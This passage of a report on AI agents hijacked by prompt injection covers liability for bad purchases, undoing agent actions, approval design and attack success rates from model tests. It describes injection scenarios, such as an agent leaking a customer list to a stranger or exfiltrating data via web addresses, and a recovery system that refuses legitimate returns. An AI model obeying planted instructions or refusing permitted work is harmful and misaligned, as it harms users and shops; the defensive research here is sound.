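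Users who regret a purchase may also exploit the uncertainty by falsely claiming that the agent misunderstood them or that a web page hijacked it. An honest merchant would have little evidence to rebut the claim. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

### Who should pay

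AI companies have an incentive to leave the loss with users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Making users pay for a hijacking would do little to prevent it. They choose what to delegate and could set lower limits or give clearer instructions, but they can't see hidden text in a page they never visit.

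Merchants may pay in practice because issuers can pass disputed charges to them. The first group of lawyers on Mondaq expect large merchants to shift some of this risk to AI platforms by contract, which smaller merchants will find harder. The case for charging the merchant is much stronger when a shop left malicious instructions in its own customer reviews than when a gift-card retailer's only part in the fraud was to fill an order.

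Under American Express's promise, the issuer pays for agent errors. American Express can limit this cost by choosing which agents to register and refusing claims based on vague instructions. It is often the issuer, network and acquirer for the same payment, so it can see more of the transaction than an ordinary bank can. The same promise might cost other issuers more.

A New York enforcement attorney told The Clearing House's annual conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's report of 19 November 2026. Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, describes what seem to be the same remarks. The attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect AI companies if their agents mishandle users' money, and that consumers might sue under product liability law, which makes companies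 pay for harm from defective products.

The provider is well placed to prevent hijackings because it can examine the text that reached the agent, and a fix for one user's agent can protect all the others. But the attorney's view is not a court ruling, and American courts often reject product liability claims for purely financial losses. A provider that had to cover every bad purchase would also have reason to refuse useful but vague requests. Congress is considering a bill on misconduct by agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act, but Dickinson Wright describes it as a response to agents that hack computer systems, not to those that attackers trick into buying things.

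Wagman wants a rule, set in advance, for who pays when something goes wrong, perhaps charging whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Insurers could then price the risk. She doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will agree on such a rule, since each would prefer that someone else pay. She also proposes that providers owe their users a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants could have its agents favour those merchants over its users. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now.

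The cheapest way to prevent a loss depends on how the agent was hijacked. If the agent spends $600 when its mandate allows only $450, the merchant and its payment processor could have stopped the purchase by checking the mandate. If the agent stays within the mandate but follows hidden instructions, the agent's provider had the best chance to notice. If the user approves an accurate description of a camera from a fake shop, the acquirer that agreed to handle the shop's payments might have discovered that the shop was fake.

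## Undoing or holding back an agent's other actions

A hijacked agent can do a lot of harm without paying anyone. If it deletes files or emails confidential records to a stranger, there is no payment for an issuer to refund or an acquirer to cover. Recovery depends on whether the action itself is reversible, who can reverse it, and how long they have.

### Restoration and compensation

People use "undo" for two different things. One is exact restoration, which puts everything back as it was, as when someone reopens yesterday's version of a document. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore it must already have the power to do so alone. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

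A compensating action offsets the effect of an earlier one but leaves some difference behind. For example, cancelling a flight undoes the booking but incurs a $150 fee. A chargeback is also a compensating action, because the shop doesn't get its camera back. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the change.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth et al., 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The standard way to undo a database transaction is to restore the old data and cancel every later transaction that relied on the changed data, which can set off further cancellations. With compensation, the shop leaves the later transactions in place and decides what to correct. It might give store credit,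 keep the supplier order and take the customer off the list.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to handle database transactions that run so long that they delay others. A long transaction is split into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions correct the partial work.

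Call the steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, and give each step *T*ᵢ a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to language-model agents that book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agents book the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home, in that order. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. If the train costs $20 to cancel, the hotel nothing and the flight $150, the traveller loses $170 and has no trip. Cancelling in reverse order makes sense because later bookings depend on earlier ones. If the process stalls halfway, the traveller still has the flight, which is more useful than having the train without it.

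SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip. Chang and Geng tested it on planning problems, not real cancellations. In one, a family wants Thanksgiving dinner at 6:00 and the father's flight is three hours late. The language model Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM stores such constraints separately and has other agents check the plan against them. The test covers forgotten constraints and doesn't show how often compensation works after an agent has taken real actions.

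Later systems use similar methods. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a program for users who change their minds partway through a task. The program finds the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new instruction, reverses or compensates for the work from that point on, and plans again. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over and discarded less than a fourteenth as many completed steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services. STRATUS keeps a stack of its agents' actions and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to reverse them.

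All these systems need a signal to start undoing actions, such as a failed booking or a new instruction. A hijacking may not produce one, because every step can succeed. Korth and his colleagues describe a similar case, in which the database finds nothing wrong with a transaction but outside information later shows it was a mistake. Someone has to supply that information before compensation can begin.

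### One hijacked session

Suppose a sales manager asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. One message contains hidden instructions. At 9:00 the agent changes a discount in the firm's shared price list, deletes Thursday's meeting with a client, emails a list of 2,000 customers to an outside address and gives a stranger access to a shared folder. The manager notices at 3:00 in the afternoon. Assume that the firm's software keeps old file versions and deleted calendar events for 30 days. (Real periods depend on the product and its settings.)

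| Action | What someone can restore | Who can do it | Until when | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the price list | The earlier text | Anyone who can edit the file and open its history | 30 days | Quotes that staff sent with the wrong discount |
| Deletes the meeting | The calendar entry | The manager or an administrator | 30 days, but in practice before Thursday | Guests who saw a cancellation and made other plans |
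| Emails the customer list | Nothing | Nobody | Never | A copy in a stranger's hands |
| Grants access to the folder | The earlier permissions | The manager or an administrator | Any time | Whatever the stranger copied in six hours |

A saga would reverse these actions from last to first, so it would start by removing the stranger's access to the folder. That order is right here, but only because the agent granted access last. If the agent had granted access first, the saga would leave the folder open until the end. After a hijacking, the firm should first stop whatever is still doing harm, including the agent itself, and then repair the file and the calendar.

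A bank can replace stolen money, but nobody can make the emailed list secret again. Deleting the message, even from the stranger's mailbox, doesn't remove what the stranger has read or saved. The firm can only warn its customers and pay for some of the harm.

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. A correction works well if the email gave the wrong meeting time but does nothing if it sent a customer list to an outsider, so no single label for an email tool can be right for every message.

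Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help with the email either. An agent returned to its state at 8:59 has no memory of sending the message and may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent repeats.

### How a restored copy can erase later work

Restoring an earlier version of the price list looks easy, but it can also erase legitimate changes made since then. Suppose a colleague adds a new product at noon, and at 3:00 the manager restores the version from 8:59. This corrects the discount but also removes the new product.

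Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the current file with the versions from before and just after the agent's edit, and tries to remove only the agent's change. They ran each case on four small text files and got the same result on all four.

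| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

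Databases have the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its original state, but also destroyed the other person's row. A check that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

In Git, a tool programmers use to record changes to files, an agent saved one change and a contributor then saved another. The command for removing the latest change therefore removed the contributor's from the record and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk.

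Whether even closing a browser tab could be fully undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These are small tests on invented files, chosen to probe particular claims. They show that a recovery method can fail, but not how often it would fail in an office. The later changes also came one at a time, whereas real colleagues may be typing while the restoration runs.

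In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM, a system that shows a conflict marker when someone else changes a document during the agent's task, so the user can choose which version to keep. In a study of how 37 participants felt about recovery, people felt more in control with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Nobody recovered more with one interface than with the other, because the researchers replayed the agent's work so that its results were the same with both.

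### Five classes of tool

An agent's software could decide when to stop and ask for permission based on how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of reversibility and have labelled 536 tools with them. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
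|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Meets the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access | Ask each time | 39 |
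| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction and similar effects | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 |

Of the tools, 203 can change something. Of these, 115 (57%) are in the most irreversible class, and only 49 (24%) are restorable or compensable. The table counts tools, not how often agents use them, so it doesn't show that 57% of what agents do is irreversible. Each tool's label is based on the broadest thing it can do, so a database tool that accepts any command could go in R4 even if people mostly use it for harmless ones. Further rules can lower the class of particular commands.

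The labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI help. In a review of 150 tools, one of the authors rated 148, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher, meaning less reversible. The reviewer agreed with just one of the 31 R1 labels. The review can't establish which set of labels is right, because a co-author did it with AI assistance, but the disagreements suggest that the draft labels may overstate how well actions can be undone.

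MCP already lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their five classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the result differed from the draft label for 118 of them. The marks can't express compensation. If an agent had to ask permission for tools in class R2 or above, using the marks instead of the draft labels would change the treatment of 61 tools. Twenty would no longer need permission, and 41 would start to need it.

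### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Some of the runs contained prompt injections. They could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and they counted how many of those actions each rule would have paused for approval.

A simple rule requiring confirmation before any change to data would have paused 18 of the 29, while the paper's session guard would have paused all of them. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

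All 11 extra cases depend on how the rule treats web pages. Opening a page looks like reading, but an agent can put stolen text into the web address it requests, which sends the text to the site's owner. With web visits counted as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18 attacks. The test is therefore good evidence for monitoring where an agent browses after it has seen private data, but weaker evidence that the five classes themselves help.

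In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895. Both numbers are high. The guard would have stopped the agent at more than a fifth of its tool calls, and only 119 of the 770 tasks the agent completed correctly would have run without a request for approval.

Saving copies of files barely reduced this burden. The researchers simulated a private backup before each of the 59 recorded additions to files, and 15 qualified as restorable. That removed 14 requests from the runs with injections and only one from the ordinary runs.

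The researchers' method also limits what the perfect score shows. The score excludes another 18 attacks that reached their goals, because the researchers couldn't tie them to one action. The researchers also had to translate the benchmark's tools into their classes by hand. A replay can't show what a user would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Refusing actions with no way back

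POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, doesn't rely on a fixed class for each tool. Before an agent makes a change, it searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, given the current state of the records. It uses rules that a person has written about which actions undo which. Each step in the sequence gets a score φ between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence *π* scores only as well as its weakest step *u*:

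φ(*π*) = min φ(*u*), over every step *u* in *π*.

An exact inverse can score 1, and a cancellation with a small loss can score 0.855. A recovery sequence that needs both scores 0.855. If the action also has an effect outside the system, that part scores 0, and so does the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete recovery sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average score for completing tasks rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks, but five scored lower on shop tasks. POLAR often refused to process returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want and a shop's agent is meant to handle.

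It is unclear whether the search for a way back accounts for the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, the full version of POLAR raised the airline score by 0.080, and a version that accepted only exact inverses raised it by 0.087. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so the second version refused almost every change. Weaker models may make so many wrong changes that refusing nearly all of them helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task scores don't measure harm prevented, and they didn't test POLAR against attackers.

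Both projects depend on someone correctly describing what each tool does. Waghmare and Sufi's system asks for permission where POLAR refuses. This causes an interruption but leaves the shop's customer a way to get the return.

Most research on agents with lasting memory doesn't address rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 can correct only the agent's own memory, so Ding and colleagues think the figure almost certainly overstates how many can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey is selective, so 6% is not an estimate for all agent software.

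### Holding an action back

Delaying or limiting an action is often easier than reversing it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six alternatives to allowing or denying a request. Software can pause the agent, refer the request to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back the action.

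In the sales manager's session, the agent could have been limited to writing drafts. The email with the customer list would then have stayed private in her drafts folder until she sent it, and she could easily have deleted it instead. However, she would have had to send every message herself.

Soft deletion does something similar for the calendar. The event goes to a bin, and the software destroys it only after the retention period.

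Delayed sending helps only if someone is likely to notice in time. Suppose that half of the hijackings still undetected come to light every four hours. A delay of *D* hours then gives someone a chance to stop a share

1 − 2^(−*D*/4)

of the bad messages. A 30-second "undo send" button would catch about one in 700, a four-hour delay half, and a full day 98%. The short delay suits a person who spots a typing error just after pressing "send". It does little for someone who has left the agent to work alone. A day's delay on every email would make the agent useless for most correspondence, but a firm might accept one for attachments going to new addresses.

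A spending cap limits a loss because the loss is an amount of money. Similar caps work for some other actions, such as a limit of ten file deletions a day. They work badly for disclosure, because an agent limited to one email a day can attach the records of all 2,000 customers to that email.

A list of approved destinations is a better defence here. If the agent could write only to colleagues and existing clients, it couldn't have sent the customer list to the stranger directly. The approved list would also have to cover web addresses and shared folders, since the agent could send data through either. It can't stop the agent from posting the data on an approved site that the attacker can read. It would also repeatedly block an agent whose job is to find new clients.

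Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material can no longer send anything outside the firm. This rule resembles the session guard, except that it blocks the action instead of asking first. Tallam built the core of the system, which reached decisions within a few millionths of a second, but did not test the whole design with working agents.

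### Asking a person too often

Human approval can stop any action if the person looks carefully at each request, but the number of requests would probably make that hard. In the replayed runs, the session guard made an average of 1.57 requests per ordinary task, so someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 16 requests a day. If an attacker hijacked one task in 1,000, the user would answer roughly 1,570 harmless requests for every task with a real attack. At European fraud rates, one alert in 42 from the illustrative fraud model described earlier concerned a real fraud, so bank analysts have an easier time.

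People tend to stop reading such requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people supervise automation less well when they mostly watch it, and that they rely too much on systems that are usually right. That research concerns automation in general, and neither the replay nor the POLAR experiments measured how carefully people answer an agent's requests, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. A company could measure it by randomly adding harmless fake attacks to its employees' requests and recording how many they approve as the daily number of requests grows.

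Fatigue can make a broader rule worse than a narrower one. If users refuse 90% of the bad actions that the simple rule shows them, they stop 56% of the total, because the rule pauses only 18 of 29. A rule that pauses all 29 would stop fewer if its extra requests pushed the refusal rate below 56%. The session guard adds only nine requests to 1,895, so it should hardly affect users' attention, but a rule that asked about every web page might tire them.

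Reversibility can help decide which requests are worth making. Let *t* be the cost of interrupting the user, *s* the share of bad actions the user would refuse and *L* the loss from a bad action. By the same reasoning as for card challenges, asking is worthwhile when the probability *p* of a bad action satisfies

*p* > *t*/(*sL* + *t*).

Suppose an interruption costs 50 cents of the user's time and the user refuses half of the bad actions. For a file edit that would cost $20 to fix, the agent should ask only if the chance of a hijacking is above about one in 21 (4.8%). For a disclosure that would cost $50,000, the threshold is one in 50,000. This calculation leaves out fatigue. Each needless request makes the user less likely to read the important ones, which strengthens the case for letting reversible edits through.

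### When the backup fails too

A saved copy is no use if the hijacked agent can delete it. An agent with full control of the manager's folder could use her permissions to change the price list, remove the earlier versions and empty the bin. Some file stores keep only a fixed number of old versions, so the agent could push out the good one by saving many trivial edits. If the agent can change the settings for a sending delay or the destination list, it could also switch off the delay or add the attacker to the list.

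The firm can prevent this by keeping backups under a separate account. The agent's software can add copies to that account but can't alter or remove them before the retention period ends. Restoring a file should add a new version and leave the others in place, so that a hijacked agent can't use the restore command to destroy good work.

Waghmare and Sufi require the agent to wait until the system confirms that it has saved the old version. In their tests, when the system couldn't save a copy, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. They did not test what happens when permissions change or a backup expires.

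Old versions may expire before anyone notices a small change. A missing file is obvious, but an altered discount may go unnoticed until the accounts are checked at the end of the quarter. If the agent made the change on day 1 and an accountant finds it on day 75, a 30-day history no longer holds the correct version. Keeping versions for a year would solve this, but the firm would also keep confidential text for up to a year after its staff thought they had deleted it.

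The agent's memory may need restoring too. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant a false memory in one session that takes effect much later, and that deleting a memory can leave copies in summaries the agent made from it. To find the damage, the firm needs to have recorded which memories led to which actions as they happened. If the manager repairs the price list but leaves the false memory in place, the agent may change the discount again the next morning.

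## Comparing fraud loss rates with prompt-injection success rates

Criminals take about 0.064% of the money people spend on cards worldwide. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026, a single prompt injection succeeded about 0.2% of the time. The first figure is a share of spending and the second is a share of attempted attacks, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that agents are three times as risky as cards.

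### Turning a success rate into a loss

A card fraud rate is the fraud that got past screening as a share of all card spending, nearly all of which is legitimate. An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a particular test. Because every case in the test is an attack, the rate doesn't show how often agents in actual use are attacked or how much harm follows.

The attack success rate for fraud on British cards was about 31% by value in 2025, but losses were only 5.7 basis points (0.057%) of spending.

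To compare agents with cards, one has to estimate what an agent loses:

expected loss per action = exposure × success rate × damage × (1 − share recovered).

Exposure is the share of actions in which the agent meets an attack. Damage is the average cost of a successful attack, and the last term removes whatever the victim gets back. (A refund from a bank counts as recovery for the user, but the bank still bears the loss.)

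As an illustration, suppose an agent meets an attack in one action out of 10,000, 1% of attacks succeed, each success costs $50,000, and nobody recovers anything. The expected loss is

0.0001 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $0.05.

An expected loss of 5 cents on a $100 purchase is 5 basis points, slightly less than the global card fraud rate. If the agent instead meets an attack in one action out of 100, with the same 1% success rate, the expected loss is $5, or 500 basis points.

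Basis points make sense only for actions that involve an amount of money. An agent that summarises email spends no money, so its losses are easier to state per action.

The damage figure must also be an average over successful attacks rather than all attacks. Suppose 99 out of 100 attacks are crude, succeed 0.1% of the time and cost $100 when they do. The remaining attack is skilled, succeeds 20% of the time and costs $100,000 when it does. Multiplying the average success rate by the average damage the 100 attacks would each do if they succeeded gives about $3 per attack. The expected loss is actually about $200 per attack, because the attack most likely to succeed also does the most damage.

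### What the latest tests found

The system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model, reports four kinds of prompt-injection test. The table gives the results with the model's extended reasoning turned on. The coding and computer-use tests used safeguards called probes, which inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

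| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacker | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1,130 attacks that people had devised against various models | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, trained against earlier models, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
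| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Automated, trained on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. An earlier public competition drew more than 272,000 attempts, and Gray Swan reports that no model was immune.

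On the benchmark, 3.1% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 20.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. Anthropic published this comparison, which tested other companies' models through their public services. Those services may include extra safeguards.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the direct injections from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). That is about one-sixtieth of its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than through the chat. Outside content is the more important route for an agent that reads web pages for its user.

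Less information is available on newer models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which imply failure rates of 0.01% for direct injection and 2.87% for indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness is in operating a screen. Users who choose a cheaper model may therefore get an agent that is easier to hijack.

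The next table applies the formula to the single-attempt rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It shows how often an agent making $100 purchases could face an attack before its losses reached the global card rate of 6.4 basis points, assuming nobody recovers any money.

| Success rate | Damage of $400 | Damage of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | One purchase in 13 | One purchase in 1,560 |
| 3.1% | One purchase in 194 | One purchase in 24,200 |

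Limiting the damage to $400 makes more difference here than choosing the more resistant model. The table assumes that real attackers do as well as those in the test, but they could do better or worse. Anthropic points out that they usually can't practise on the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But they can choose attacks that nobody has tested.

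### More than one attempt

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. We can check this calculation against figures for two older models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat.

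| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time because the attempts aren't independent: some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. A company whose work resembles that scenario would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

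The formula can also predict too few successes, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test in which attackers could respond to a model's refusals over several messages. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of these longer attacks. Cisco's attackers talked to the model directly, though, whereas someone who hides text in a web page may never see the agent's reply and would then have to practise on their own copy of the agent.

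*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, 2025) reports that attackers got past several defences by adapting to them, although the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. More recently, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the auto mode of its programming agent, Claude Code, in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

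Zero successes would be weak evidence of perfect security even if attackers never changed their methods. After *n* independent tests with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack beat auto mode. The ten attempts within each scenario are not independent, so if each scenario counts as one test, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. A larger sample of the commissioned firm's attacks would have lowered this limit without revealing Rehberger's attack.

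### Scoring agents the way banks score payments

A bank can notice unusual spending without knowing how a thief got the card number. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*. After the model proposes an action, their software scores the whole session so far and then allows the action, blocks it or restricts it, for example by asking the user to confirm.

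The scoring model is a set of 180 boosted decision trees, of the kind that many card fraud systems use, with 42 features. Some describe the latest text, such as phrases that try to override earlier instructions. Others come from fraud detection, such as whether the agent is emailing an unfamiliar address, how many of its last three steps used a risky tool, and how soon it sent something outside after reading a sensitive file. Reading a payroll file and sending an email are each normal, but emailing a stranger straight after reading the file is suspicious.

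The researchers generated 12,000 artificial sessions from templates and kept 2,400 for the final test, half of them attacks. They compared their detector with three others. (In the table, precision is the share of alerts that are correct.)

| Detector | Attack sessions stopped | Precision | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 68% | 1.00 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Language model reading the latest text | 15% | 1.00 | 43 milliseconds |
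| Language model reading the last three turns | 77% | 0.99 | 43 milliseconds |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 92% | 0.90 | 4.6 milliseconds |

The 11 fraud-style features contributed most to detection. A version that used only those features stopped 87% of attacks. In the same experiments, removing them from the full detector cut the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%.

However, the test is much easier than real use. The researchers wrote the templates for four types of attack and designed features to recognise the same patterns. No attacker tried to get around the finished detector. Someone who knew the rules could wait several steps before sending the file, or send it to an address the agent had already used. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't reflect the variety of real attacks.

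The precision of 0.90 would also fall sharply in ordinary use. The detector flagged 66% of the points in a session that it should have flagged. If half of the points in the test came from attacks, as half of the sessions did, a precision of 0.90 implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. If only one point in 1,000 came from an attack, about one alert in 112 would be correct. For the language model that read three turns, roughly one alert in 11 would be correct, although it missed more attacks and took nine times as long. At realistic attack rates, the language model might be the better choice despite being slower.

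A user may never learn that their agent forwarded a file, so the provider would lack the steady supply of confirmed cases that card companies get from disputes.

### Whether a low success rate is good enough

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that developers should assume some attacks will succeed. It compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person instead of breaking into a computer. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring that told the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. It worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says filters that look for malicious text usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

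OpenAI treats the agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer limits how much the worker can refund. The formula supports this approach. An agent that falls for half of all attacks but can lose only $100 each time has an expected loss of $50 per attack, compared with $500 for an agent that falls for 1% of attacks but can lose $50,000 each time.

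In a test on a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the AI agent running the machine. It cut one item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to list an expensive item at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The possible loss was still small because the agent controlled only a vending machine.

The comparison with a customer-service worker is weaker for confidential information, which has no equivalent of a $100 refund limit. ChatGPT instead tries to detect when an agent is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This helps only if the software detects the transfer and the user reads any confirmation request. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail before this stage because of the model's training, but it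 doesn't give a number.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more pessimistic about prevention. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), he welcomes the lower success rates but says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on his website, argues that developers can block each technique once someone discovers it, but that the supply of new ones is endless. It compares an agent's actions to coin flips that usually come up heads but will eventually come up tails.

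The claim of impossibility is stronger than the evidence for it because, according to the same essay, nobody knows whether a language model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be made immune to prompt injection. The coin-flip argument also proves less than it seems to. Card issuers accept similar odds because the average loss is small.

The stronger reason not to rely on a low success rate is that attackers don't choose their methods at random. Once someone finds an attack that works 70% of the time, they can keep using it until the developer fixes the weakness. In the earlier illustration, raising the success rate from 1% to 70% raises the expected loss from 5 basis points to 350, even if the agent faces no more attacks. It would probably face more, since criminals have good reason to repeat an attack that works.

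Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against using agents where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage (Willison, 2026). His reason is that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.05%. That rate might be acceptable for a $400 purchase, but the estimate applies only to attackers like those who took part.

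Taken literally, Willison's rule would bar agents from sending any message that can't be recalled. The rule should also depend on how much damage an action could do. Telling a colleague the wrong time for lunch is irreversible but harmless, whereas a company might never recover from publishing its customers' medical records. Before letting an agent handle such records, a company should consider what would happen if a highly successful attack appeared tomorrow, as well as how much damage the average attack does.

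### What real losses would show

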